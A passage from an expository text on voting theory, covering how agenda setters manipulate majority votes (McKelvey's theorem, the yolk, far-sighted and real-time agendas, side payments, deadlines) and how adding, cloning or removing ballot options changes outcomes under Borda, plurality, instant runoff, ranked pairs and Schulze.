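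Saari connected the formula with the rule for electing popes. After several contested elections between popes and antipopes, the Third Lateran Council of 1179 raised the requirement from a simple majority of cardinals to two-thirds. A rival who starts with the other third then has to persuade half of the pope's supporters to switch in order to replace him. 2q − n is roughly the number of people who would have to defect, so upsetting the result takes about one new issue per defector.

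The error that Banks found did not affect McKelvey's theorems of 1976 and 1979. Those theorems assume there is no stable point, and Plott's condition had already shown that only a special kind of committee has one.

### How far one vote can move the result

Neither the three-voter committee nor the altered five-voter committee has a stable point, so McKelvey's theorem applies equally to both. In practice, manipulating one would be very different from manipulating the other.

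The difference lies in how close the median lines come to meeting at a single point. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If there is a Condorcet winner, the yolk shrinks to that point. For the three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with a radius of 1.76. For the five voters, its radius is about 0.1.

Suppose the current option is at distance d from the centre of the yolk, which has radius r. The longest successful jump is across the centre to the far side. The farthest median line is at most d + r from the current option, so the option's reflection across that line is at most 2(d + r) away. The centre is d away in the same direction, so the new option is at most d + 2r from the centre. Each vote can therefore take the committee at most 2r further out, and Feld and colleagues conclude that k votes can take it no further than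 d + 2kr from the centre.

In the three-voter example, 2r is 3.51. The starting point is 0.34 from the centre of the yolk and (9.7, 9.7) is 11.23 from it. Three votes could not have covered the difference, so the path used the fewest votes possible, four. For the five voters, 2r is only 0.2. Moving the committee's choice from the centre of their yolk to an option 4 away, about as far out as the outer members' ideal points, would take at least 20 votes. The committee would have to accept a new proposal in every vote, while the proposals moved back and forth across the middle.

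Even these figures can understate the number of votes a setter needs. Feld and colleagues consider three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle and a setter who starts at the centre and wants to reach a point just under 4r away. By the formula, two votes could be enough, but she needs at least three.

The yolk also helps explain why the theorem holds. When there is no stable point, at least three median lines touch the edge of the yolk and form a triangle around it. Any option is on the same side of at least one of these lines as the yolk's centre, and reflecting the option across that line moves it further from the centre. The setter can repeat this to move as far out as she likes. Once the current option is more than 2r further from the centre than her target, the target wins the next vote.

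From (9.7, 9.7), for example, she could have proposed (6, 6) and won unanimously. All three members also prefer (2, 2), where they started, to (6, 6), so the committee would have voted unanimously for an outcome that every member liked less than the starting point.

Moving the outcome toward the centre is much easier than moving it away. Feld and colleagues proved that a setter can get any option closer to the centre than the default in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk, so a moderate result takes little skill. An extreme result may take a very long agenda. If the setter has to announce the agenda in advance and the voters are far-sighted, she can get no further than d + 4r, however many votes she schedules.

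Limits on how much a proposal may change have a similar effect. Feld and colleagues calculated what happens when the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may differ from the current option by more than 6. At a distance of 2 from the centre, the setter can still move the outcome 2 further out in a single vote, as she could without the limit. At a distance of 10, she can move it at most 0.58 further out, and at 30 only 0.2. From these distances she can't jump across the middle, and most of the nearby options that are further out lose.

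Schofield studied the extreme case, where the result must move continuously. From (2, 2), voters 2 and 3 would support a gradual increase in both budgets up to (3, 3), which lies on the line between their ideal points. Any further increase would move the result away from both ideal points, so they would stop supporting it. McKelvey's setter jumped over this line. Miller notes that in two dimensions a continuous path stays essentially within the set of Pareto-optimal options, here the triangle, and that people often confuse Schofield's theorem with McKelvey's.

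How severe these limits are depends on the size of real yolks. Feld and colleagues expected them to be small compared with the spread of opinion, and thought that adding voters would probably shrink them further. This is plausible for an electorate with many shades of opinion, but not for one made up of a few solid blocs. If each of the three voters above is replaced by a party of 1,001 people with identical views, the yolk still has a radius of 1.76, and the same four proposals each pass by 2,002 votes to 1,001.

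### Large electorates

Gordon Tullock thought the problem was unimportant in practice. In *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967), he considered a large number of voters spread evenly over a rectangle. The options that could beat the centre would all lie in a tiny area around it. In a passage that Tovey quotes, Tullock predicted that most voters would then feel that new proposals were "splitting hairs," and that "the motion to adjourn will carry."

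The argument was informal, and nobody proved or refuted it for more than two decades, until Tovey proved a general version in 1991. He assumed that voters come from a *centred* population, in which any straight line that misses the centre has less than half of the population on the side away from the centre. He also assumed that voters support a change only if it brings the result closer to their ideal point by at least a minimum amount ε. However small ε is, the probability that the committee has a stable point approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The same holds if every new proposal must differ from the current option by at least ε.

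The argument needs both assumptions. If voters act on every improvement, however small, a large electorate is no more stable than a small one, and Tovey's own result for even numbers shows that it can be less stable. A larger sample from a centred population shrinks the yolk. Once the yolk's radius falls below ε, no proposal can improve on the centre by enough to win a majority.

Tovey gave several reasons to expect a threshold. Change is costly. When Congress overhauled the US tax code in 1986, a newspaper reported an estimate that compliance would cost American business $100 billion. People also know less about a new policy than about the present one, and they can't tell nearly identical options apart. Some changes are too small for anyone to propose. Legislators argue over tax rates in whole percentages, for example.

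The assumption of a centred population is harder to defend. Positions in the US Senate in 1985 formed two large opposing clusters and a small one in the middle. Tovey judged that they looked roughly consistent with the assumption, but he knew of no statistical test for it, and he doubted that real populations are perfectly centred. If they aren't, the yolk doesn't shrink to nothing, and ε has to be larger than its remaining radius. For the altered five-voter committee, a threshold just above 0.1 is enough. For the three parties of 1,001, his theorem guarantees stability only when people ignore improvements of up to 1.76, on a map where their ideal points are 6 to 8.5 apart.

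A threshold also slows a setter who starts away from the centre. It reduces the furthest she can move outward in one vote from 2r to 2r − ε, so she cannot move outward at all once ε reaches 2r. When the yolk is small, even slight reluctance to change can therefore block outward movement.

But stability of this kind doesn't ensure a good result. Voters who are reluctant to change will keep a mildly bad default as readily as a good one. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, give an example with four voters and five options. One option is unbeaten but beats none of the others, so the group will end up with it only if it starts there.

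### A path and someone to choose it

McKelvey's theorem proves that a series of majority votes can lead to an extreme result, but it does not give the probability that a committee will follow such a path. The path consists of specific proposals in a specific order, so members who propose whatever they like are unlikely to hit on it by chance. They are even less likely to stop at its end, because many other proposals would win the next vote. The theorem therefore does not support the broader claim, which some political scientists drew from it, that anything can happen under majority rule. William Riker later applied that idea to episodes in American history.

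Fiorina and Shepsle argued in 1980 that instability is a property of a model, and that whether the model describes a particular committee remains to be shown. Results that look erratic may also be easy to predict from something the model leaves out. They imagined a committee whose decisions change sharply from one meeting to the next but always match the ideal point of whoever is in the chair. The rota of chairs could explain these decisions, though majority preferences alone could not. The constructive lesson they drew from the theorems was that features other than majority rule must be settling the outcome.

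McKelvey himself later showed, in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986), that several quite different procedures, including competition between two candidates, lead to similar results. Feld and colleagues concluded that the theorem matters most where there is no such competition and one person controls the agenda.

That still leaves a good deal of power to whoever writes the rules. Suppose the roads and schools committee may change only one budget at a time, a common restriction. Voters 1 and 3 first bring the change in roads spending down to 0, and voters 1 and 2 then do the same for schools. The committee is now at (0, 0), voter 1's ideal point, and no change to a single budget can pass. A majority would prefer to go back to (2, 2), but the rule doesn't allow the committee to change both budgets at once.

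Suppose the committee votes first on the total increase and then on the difference between the two budgets. Voters 2 and 3 both want a total of 6. On the difference, voter 2 wants roads to get 6 more than schools, voter 3 wants schools to get 6 more than roads, and voter 1 wants them equal, so equality wins. The result is (3, 3), which is also stable as long as members vote on one question at a time. Miller notes that the outcome of such a procedure generally depends on how the issues are divided. In this example, a chair who wanted no new spending would hold separate votes on roads and schools, while one who wanted more of both would hold votes on the total and the difference.

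## Agendas when voters look ahead

Members of the roads and schools committee never considered where the next vote would take them, so McKelvey's setter could lead them to a budget that nobody wanted. Voters who look ahead can refuse the first step. From the 1980s, many theorists thought this foresight firmly limited a setter's power, and under one common procedure it does. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proved that the limit often disappears if the setter can wait for each result before making her next proposal.

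Their example has four options, w, x, y and z. The setter likes them in that order, with w best, and she makes proposals but has no vote. The default is z, her least favourite. Three voters rank the options like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

In two-way votes, y beats z, x beats y and w beats x, each by two to one. The setter prefers the losing option in the other three votes, where z beats x and y beats w by two to one, and z beats w unanimously. All three voters therefore prefer the default, z, to the setter's favourite, w.

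If the voters vote sincerely, she still gets w by announcing an amendment agenda of y, then x, then w. Voters 2 and 3 replace z with y, voters 1 and 2 replace y with x, and voters 1 and 3 replace x with w.

### Working backwards from the last vote

If the voters are far-sighted and the setter announces the same agenda, we can predict what they will do by starting with the last vote, where there is nothing left to look ahead to, and working back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

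In the last vote, w beats x but loses to y or z. Replacing y with x in the second vote would therefore lead to w, while refusing would lead to y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they refuse, even though x is voter 2's favourite. In the first vote, passing y leads to y. Keeping z leads to z, since nobody would let x replace z knowing that w would then replace x. So y passes and wins the next two votes.

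The setter can do better with a shorter agenda, x followed by y.

| Vote | Final result if the proposal passes | Final result if it fails | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against z | x | y | 1 and 2 |
| y against x | y | x | 3 |

Voter 1 prefers z to x, but he can't keep z. If x fails, y comes up next and beats z, and y is his worst option. The setter doesn't want y either. She puts it on the agenda because it makes refusing x unattractive.

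### Covering

The setter cannot get w from these voters with any amendment agenda she fixes in advance. She would need a later proposal to play the role that y played for x, by beating z but losing to w. If it lost to z, the voters would keep z, and if it beat w, it would replace w as well. Only y beats z, but y also beats w.

One option *covers* another when a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. Here z covers w but not x, because y beats z and loses to x. Shepsle and Weingast (1981) argued that the way a legislature builds its agenda constrains what a majority can do. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1984), they proved that with far-sighted voters and a fixed amendment agenda, a setter can get any option that the default does not cover, and no others. She never needs more than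 two proposals, with the option she wants first and the threat second.

If all voters prefer the default to some option, the default covers that option, because anyone who prefers a third option to the default also prefers it to the option they all like less. Far-sighted voters facing a fixed amendment agenda can therefore never end up with a result that they all like less than the default, whereas McKelvey's sincere voters could.

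Theorists also study the *uncovered set*, the options that no other option covers. An uncovered option beats each rival directly or beats something that beats that rival. In spatial voting, these options lie near the middle. Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, proved that in two dimensions every uncovered option is within 3.7 yolk radii of the yolk's centre. That distance is less than 0.4 for the slightly unbalanced five-member committee in the previous section, but 6.5 for the roads and schools committee, which takes in every member's ideal point and so rules out very little. When three voters' ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the whole triangle is uncovered.

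An option can be uncovered and still not be the outcome of any agenda. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which outcomes a chair can get from far-sighted voters when she must include every option and controls only the order. A chain starts with any option, adds one that beats it, then one that beats both, and continues until no option beats everything in the chain. The options that can end up at the top of a finished chain make up the *Banks set*. In the example, x, y and z are in the set, but w is not. A chain can finish with x on top of y, but one with w on top of x can always be extended with z, which beats both.

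Narrowing the uncovered set to the Banks set matters only for long agendas. The *top cycle* is the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside the group. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *The structure of the Banks set*, report that the Banks set and the uncovered set are identical when the top cycle has six options or fewer. Rules about the order of voting can matter far more. If the default must come last, only an option that beats it directly can win, so the setter gets y whatever else she does.

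### Agendas that stop at the first majority

Parliaments that use the *successive* procedure adopt the first proposal to win a majority. Suppose the setter announces the order w, x, y, with z as the default if all three fail.

| Vote | Final result if the proposal passes | Final result if it fails | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| x | x | y | 1 and 2 |
| y | y | z | 2 and 3 |

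The group adopts w on the first ballot, and the other two votes never take place. Voters 1 and 3 accept w because they have correctly worked out that refusing it would get them x. If the voters had simply supported whatever they preferred to the default instead of looking ahead, w would have failed unanimously, x would have failed by two to one, and y would have passed, leaving voters 2 and 3 better off.

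Foresight alone therefore doesn't guarantee that voters will avoid unanimously worse results, because the guarantee also depends on the amendment procedure. With a fixed successive agenda, a setter facing voters who look ahead can get anything that a chain of majority votes could reach from the default, just as she could with sincere voters and an amendment agenda. By McKelvey's theorem, such chains can usually reach almost anything in two or more dimensions, so the choice between these two procedures greatly affects the setter's power.

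Foresight also changes which positions on an agenda are good ones. Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, proves that an amendment agenda has one option, the last to enter, that far-sighted voters will choose only if it is the Condorcet winner. Entering last is the best position when people vote sincerely. A successive agenda has two such disadvantaged options, the last proposal and the default. No agenda with more than two options can treat them all alike.

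Real legislatures often use neither procedure in its pure form. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that the reassuring results about far-sighted voters assumed amendment agendas, while many agendas in the US Congress are of other kinds. When they allowed every type of agenda found in common parliamentary practice, the agenda had more influence on the outcome, even with strategic voting.

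Horan describes a procedure that helps explain why. When members of Congress propose two incompatible amendments to a bill, they vote on one first, and if it passes, the other cannot come up. The surviving version then faces the status quo. Call the original bill C and the amended versions A and B. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat the status quo.

If the amendment that produces A comes first, rejecting it leads to B. A majority prefers A to B, so A becomes law. If the amendment that produces B comes first, rejecting it leads to C, because C beats A. A majority prefers B to C, so B becomes law. Whoever decides which amendment comes first therefore chooses between A and B. If the two amended versions had faced each other first and the winner had then faced C, far-sighted voters would have chosen B.

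### Proposing in real time

In each of these cases the setter announces the whole agenda before anyone votes. But a committee chair or party leader can often decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. Ali and colleagues call this *real-time agenda control*. It gives the setter more flexibility but makes some of her threats less credible, because voters won't believe she will propose something later if they can see that she won't want to.

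If the agenda setter has three rounds under the amendment procedure, in the last one she will propose her favourite among the options that beat the standing option: y if z is standing, x if y is standing, and w if x is standing. Voters can predict this, so they also know what final outcome each standing option will lead to with two or three rounds left.

| Option now standing | Final result with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
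|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |

She can get w by making the same three proposals that worked on sincere voters.

| Round | Vote | Final result if the proposal passes | Final result if it fails | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y against z | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | x against y | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | w against x | w | x | 1 and 3 |

All three votes are in effect the same choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. Voter 1 therefore begins by voting for y, even though it is his worst option. In round 2, voter 3 votes to replace her favourite, y, with her least favourite, x, because the setter would otherwise propose x again in the last round, when it would beat y and be the final outcome. Voter 2 votes against x, his favourite, for the same reason.

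Refusing the setter's early proposals would not preserve z, because if z survives to the last round, she will propose y, and voters 2 and 3 will accept it. Voter 1 likes y least, so with two rounds to go he will join voter 2 in accepting a proposal that leads to x. With three rounds to go, refusal would therefore lead to x, so voters 1 and 3 accept a proposal that leads to w. The setter never has to bluff, because if the voters refused at any stage, she would want to do what they expect.

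She also does not need to proceed gradually. If she proposes w in the first round, it passes by two to one because rejecting it would still lead to x, even though all three voters prefer z to w. The voters therefore lose the guarantee that a fixed amendment agenda gave them.

Far-sighted and sincere voters produce the same winners, y, x and w, so someone who saw only the result of each round could not tell them apart. The individual votes differ because a different pair of voters passes each proposal when voting is sincere, while the same pair passes all three when voters look ahead.

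### When the setter always gets her way

The method works here because, for every option except w, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if every option other than the setter's favourite has such an alternative.

Their main theorem applies when the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options, such as three rounds for four options, the setter gets her favourite from every default if and only if the decision is manipulable. When it is manipulable, each round can move the eventual result one step up her ranking until it reaches her favourite.

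When the decision isn't manipulable, there is some option that the agenda setter would like to replace but that no majority will give up for anything she likes better. If that option is the default, the voters can keep it however many rounds she schedules. A Condorcet winner is such an option unless it is her favourite.

In that situation she may be better off with a fixed agenda. Suppose the voters' rankings are instead x-w-y-z, x-y-z-w and z-w-y-x, so that x is the Condorcet winner, while the default is still z. If she can commit to proposing w and then y, she gets w, because refusing w would lead to y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to y. Since the voters look ahead, her commitment to leave x out must be credible. Without it, she would propose x if w failed, because she prefers x to y and x would pass. Voters 1 and 2 know this, so they refuse w and get x. Ali and colleagues use a similar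 example to show how commitment can help a setter.

With a short list of options, manipulability is neither rare nor guaranteed. When voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, manipulability depends mainly on the number of dimensions.

In one dimension, the condition fails whenever the setter disagrees with the median voter. Her first proposal moves policy as far toward her ideal point as Romer and Rosenthal's formula allows. After that, a majority will accept only lower proposals, so further rounds don't help her. In two dimensions, the condition fails whenever her ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. With three or more dimensions, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points.

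The reason goes back to Plott's condition for a stable point. Small sideways moves from the current policy, neither towards the setter's ideal point nor away from it, leave her almost as well off as before. In three dimensions these moves form a plane, and a majority will prefer at least one of them to the current policy unless the voters' positions balance unusually exactly. The setter picks a move that a majority prefers and tilts it slightly towards her ideal point. If the tilt is slight enough, both she and the majority gain. In two dimensions the sideways moves form only a line, and the current policy may already be the median voter's choice on it.

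Even voters who nearly agree with one another, and who all disagree with the setter, can therefore end up with an outcome at or very near her ideal point. With a fixed amendment agenda, the same voters could have kept the outcome close to the starting point.

I would, however, treat this as a claim about what is possible when the number of rounds is unlimited. In a continuous space, the theorem guarantees that enough rounds will bring the setter as close as she likes to her ideal point, but it gives no general limit on how many she will need. The proof divides the total improvement she wants by the smallest gain she can be sure of in each round. When the voters are close together and she is far away, those gains may be tiny. The voters must also act on every difference, however small, and Tovey's work on thresholds showed that this assumption can matter a great deal.

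### Side payments and bundling

With money to move around, the setter needs far fewer rounds. Suppose that three voters have $30 each, the setter has nothing, and she can propose any division of the $90 in whole dollars. Her proposals are as follows. (When she has to choose between voters who hold equal amounts, she takes the money from the one with the higher number.)

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
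|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

Sincere voters would pass each proposal, since two of them gain at least a dollar every time. Far-sighted voters also pass them. In every round, refusing leads to the round 2 division and accepting leads to the round 3 division. Voters 2 and 3 are a dollar better off under the round 3 division, so they vote yes all three times and give up nearly everything they had.

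If money is perfectly divisible, the setter can take all of it. Ali and colleagues prove that with n voters, of whom q must approve, she needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. In each round she can strip the n − q voters whose support she doesn't need. Three rounds are enough under simple majority rule, and under any rule that requires no more than two-thirds of the votes. If 90 of 100 members had to agree, ten would be enough. She can fail only if some voter's consent is indispensable. (These results require voters to break ties consistently, so that someone who is indifferent between two final results doesn't vote one way now and the other way later.)

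Adding side payments makes any decision manipulable, even one that would otherwise have a Condorcet winner. A setter who faces a resistant majority on one question therefore has a reason to attach spending to it. In the model, the possibility of payments is enough to make the decision manipulable, and she may end up paying nobody. If she can choose among public projects and decide who pays for them, she approves all of them, including those that cost more than they are worth, and passes the costs to the voters.

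The agenda setter can also gain by linking issues. When a committee is deciding two questions, adding a third can make the decision manipulable, even if the default on the third is already what she wants. This supports rules that restrict each bill to a single subject, but only if the setter can't use transfers to get around them.

When the setter can choose each proposal as she goes, it no longer matters whether a successful proposal ends the voting. Ali and colleagues prove that the amendment and successive procedures then always give the same result. Suppose the setter has three rounds and any proposal that passes is final. She proposes w in the first round. Rejecting it would lead to x, so w passes. With a fixed agenda, the procedure determined whether the outcome was x or w.

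### Deadlines

The setter's threats all depend on there being a last round. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied a setter who can keep making proposals indefinitely, and found her much weaker.

In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process ends only when the setter proposes to keep the standing option or when the voters reject a proposal. With the original four options, the setter keeps w if it is standing. If x is standing, she proposes w and it passes. If y is standing, she would like to move to x, but voters 2 and 3 refuse because they know x would then give way to w, and they prefer y to w. The group therefore moves from z to y and stops.

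With a deadline, she could offer x in the final round and the voters could be sure that it would stand. Without one, she can't promise to leave x alone, so it is harder to move them from y. If y is the default, a single vote gives her x, two or more rounds give her w, and open-ended talks leave her with y.

Ali and colleagues show that this ordering is general. A longer fixed series of votes never hurts the setter, and an open-ended process never gives her more than a single vote would. In any problem where extra rounds make a difference, at least one default leaves her best off with several rounds, worse off with one and worst off with no limit.

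Which model fits depends on the decision. A budget for a particular year has to be settled before the year ends, which limits the number of votes. Many other policies remain open to revision, and the open-ended model seems closer to those. It also covers cases where any vote might be the last but probably won't be. If the deadline becomes known in time, though, the setter recovers her power. Three rounds' notice is enough when side payments are possible under majority rule. She therefore has a motive to create a deadline if none exists, for example by declaring a crisis or attaching her proposal to something with a fixed date, such as an increase in the government's debt limit.

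### Hidden preferences and changing proposers

The 2023 theorem also assumes that the setter knows how everyone ranks the options and that only the setter may make proposals. Later work relaxes each of these assumptions, though in somewhat different settings.

*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) considers a setter who keeps making proposals until one passes. The voters' preferences differ but are correlated, and each voter has private information about circumstances that affect them all. The results assume that this information is nearly perfect and that delay does almost no harm. If all the voters are equally well informed, the setter can do as well as if she knew everything herself. If one voter knows much more than the others, her power depends on how far their preferences differ. Requiring more votes for approval can even help her. Hidden preferences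 therefore do not reliably protect a committee from the setter, though the results apply to a limiting case and a procedure that ends with the first acceptance.

Taking away the setter's monopoly has a clearer effect, at least when the options lie on a single line. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova 2024) analyses a procedure in which a randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round, and members vote between it and the previous winner. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, and only the last winner takes effect.

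Suppose there are two rounds and ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 200, so the median is 100. The first proposer's ideal is 150. If she proposes 150 and it passes, the second proposer can replace it with anything down to 50, and one with a low ideal point will choose 50. If she proposes 100, nothing can beat it in the second round. Because the ideal points are symmetric around 100, the final result averages 100 either way, but proposing 150 risks a result as low as 50. Measured by squared distance from her ideal, her expected loss is about 4,170 if she proposes 150 and 2,500 if she proposes 100, so she does better by proposing the median voter's ideal.

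Gersbach and Valkanova prove that two rounds are enough to reach the Condorcet winner when opinion is sufficiently balanced, or when either the default or the first proposer is not extreme. Otherwise it may take a few more rounds. The winner of each round is the same whether voters are sincere or far-sighted. A permanent setter with an ideal of 150 and a default of 80 would have got 120 from the same electorate.

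Their proof relies on a Condorcet winner that a cautious proposer can choose. The w-x-y-z example has none, and whoever proposes last can always find a majority for some change. Ali and colleagues suggest that voters might also defend themselves by forming blocs. If voters 2 and 3 could bind themselves to accept y and then refuse everything else, both would do better than with w. But voter 2 prefers x to y, so he would be tempted to break the agreement when the setter proposed x in the last round.

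## Adding, removing and duplicating options on a ballot

Many groups hold a single vote instead of a sequence. Each member ranks all the options, and a formula determines the winner from the rankings. The setter then cannot arrange the order of votes or use the last round as a threat, but she still controls which options are on the ballot. How much power this gives her depends on the formula.

### One more option

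On a committee of five, three members prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins a straight vote. The drafter then adds a third option, C. The first three members rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The committee uses the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot.

| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
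|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. All five members prefer B to C, so C was never a serious contender. It changes the result only because two members rank it between B and A. Their ballots now put B two places ahead of A, while the other three still put A only one place ahead of B.

With enough extra options, even a tiny minority can win this way. Suppose 90 of 100 members prefer A to B, and the drafter adds nine options that everyone ranks just below B. A is then one place ahead of B on 90 ballots and ten places behind B on the other ten, so B wins by 910 points to 900. A's supporters can do the same, so both sides have a reason to add options under the Borda count. In the committee of five, adding one option that everyone ranks just below A makes A win again, by 11 points to 9.

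### Copies that split the vote

Under *plurality* voting, where each voter names one option and the one with the most votes wins, adding an option usually hurts similar options already on the ballot. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalled running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

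Tideman defined *clones* as a group of two or more options, but not the whole ballot, such that no voter ranks an outside option between them or level with any of them. Voters need not like clones equally. In the Borda example, B and C are clones even though every voter prefers B to C.

A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether some member of its group wins, or whether any particular outside option wins. Only two of the 13 existing rules that Tideman examined meet this condition. One of those two treats every cycle at the top as a tie, so it often leaves the choice to a tie-break.

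The other was the *alternative vote*, also known as instant runoff. It eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority. If Charlotte and Michelle are clones, Charlotte is eliminated first, her 11 ballots go to Michelle, and Michelle wins. In general, an eliminated clone's ballots go to another clone as long as one remains, so the number of clones does not affect the outside options.

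But the alternative vote can eliminate a Condorcet winner that has too few first choices. Tideman wanted a rule that was also *Condorcet-consistent*, meaning that it elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This is difficult because clones can form a majority cycle among themselves.

In one of his examples, 27 people choose between four options, which could be a car park and three versions of a park. Each version of the park beats the car park by 15 votes to 12. Version 1 beats version 2 by 9 votes, version 2 beats version 3 by 13, and version 3 beats version 1 by 5. The *minimax* rule elects the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. The car park's worst defeat is by 3 votes, while those of versions 1, 2 and 3 are by 5, 9 and 13, so the car park wins despite losing every two-way vote. Without version 1, version 2 would have won, so a drafter who wanted the car park could get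 it by adding version 1 to the ballot.

Tideman's solution, *ranked pairs*, takes the two-way results in order, from most to least decisive, and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here it places version 2 above version 3, then version 1 above version 2. It ignores version 3's win over version 1, which would complete the cycle, and then places all three parks above the car park, so version 1 wins. The original rule could still fail when margins were tied. In *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) fixed this by adding a tie-breaking rule.

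The *Schulze method* compares chains of two-way victories, measuring each chain's strength by its smallest margin. Version 1 beats version 2 directly by 9. Version 2's only chain back to version 1 goes through version 3 and has a smallest margin of 5, so version 1 ranks higher. The car park beats nothing, so it has no chain. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) lists the alternative vote, ranked pairs and Schulze as independent of clones, and says most other well-studied rules based on rankings are not.

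People may still add duplicate options to a ballot if they cannot see that doing so won't help them. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proposes a formal test of whether this is easy to see. The alternative vote and ranked pairs pass, but the Schulze method fails because its count has no natural sequence of rounds.

### What clone independence leaves open

The criterion requires that some clone still win, but not that the best one win. Suppose that 60 of 100 members prefer plan X to plan Y, and the drafter adds X′, a version of X that suits her better. The members use the alternative vote and cast the following ballots.

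| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | X′ | X | Y |
| 29 | X | X′ | Y |
| 40 | Y | X | X′ |

X has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated, and X′ beats Y by 60 to 40. A clone has won, as the criterion requires, but 69 members preferred X to X′. Ranked pairs and Schulze would both elect X, which beats each of the others head to head. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) describes a stricter condition, *composition consistency*. A rule that meets it chooses the best variant of the best project, whether the group picks the project first and the variant second or votes on all the variants at once.

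The guarantee also requires exact clones, and a few voters can make it fail. Suppose that 52 of 100 members prefer X to Y. With X′ on the ballot, 24 put X first, 28 put X′ first and 48 put Y first. X is eliminated, but three of its supporters rank Y second, so Y beats X′ by 51 to 49. Two drafts of the same proposal are likely to differ in a way that matters to at least a few people, so exact clones are probably rare outside very small groups.

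### Leaving options out

Removing options can be more powerful than adding them. With two options left, the Borda count, plurality, the alternative vote, ranked pairs and Schulze all reduce to a simple majority vote. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Then A wins if the shortlist is A and B, B wins if it is B and C, and C wins if it is C and A. Whoever writes the shortlist can therefore make any of the three win under any of these rules.

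Even without a cycle, an agenda setter can get any option elected that beats at least one other, by shortlisting only those two. In the budget example, members' ideal points are 10, 25, 40, 70 and 90, and the Condorcet winner is 40. If members judge by distance, a shortlist of 10 and 90 produces a budget of 10, and one of 70 and 90 produces 70. The only ideal point she can't get elected this way is 90, because it loses to each of the others.

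The voting rule makes more difference if the drafter must keep the Condorcet winner on the list. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, that option wins whatever else she removes, and she can stop it only by adding an option that beats or ties it head to head. Under plurality or the Borda count, she can defeat it by adding options that would lose to it head to head.

But no voting rule protects a group when an option is left off the ballot, because a rule can choose only from the options listed. In the first section, the compromise V beat A, B and C. If V is missing, ranked pairs and Schulze have to pick from the other three, and no one can tell from the rankings that V would have beaten each of them. Independence of clones doesn't help, because it concerns only extra copies of options already on the ballot.

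### Candidates who step aside

Sponsors of options can also change the list. When the committee with the A, B, C cycle votes on A against B first, far-sighted voters choose B. If C's sponsor ranks the options C, A, B, she does better by withdrawing C, because A then beats B.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that no non-dictatorial voting procedure that respects unanimity can guarantee *candidate stability*, which means that when all potential candidates stand, no loser can change the winner by withdrawing. A procedure respects unanimity if a candidate whom every voter ranks first always wins, and it is dictatorial if one voter's favourite always wins. The result applies when there are at least three potential candidates and the procedure picks one winner from those who stand, using only the voters' rankings of those candidates. The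 procedure must also work for every possible set of strict rankings.

The theorem covers sequences of votes as well as formulas, and it allows voters to be far-sighted. In a 1998 draft, Dutta and colleagues also considered candidates who all rank themselves first. If none of the candidates votes, the result holds even under the weaker requirement that no losing candidate would want to withdraw. If some candidates do vote, a non-dictatorial procedure can meet that requirement.

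This is a result about what can happen for some set of rankings, and it gives no indication of how often. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, a losing candidate can change the result by leaving only when there is no Condorcet winner. Where there is no such winner, though, the effects can be surprisingly bad. The draft includes an example with these three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
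|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | Dee | Ann | Ben |
| 2 | Dee | Ann | Ben | Cat |
| 3 | Ben | Cat | Dee | Ann |

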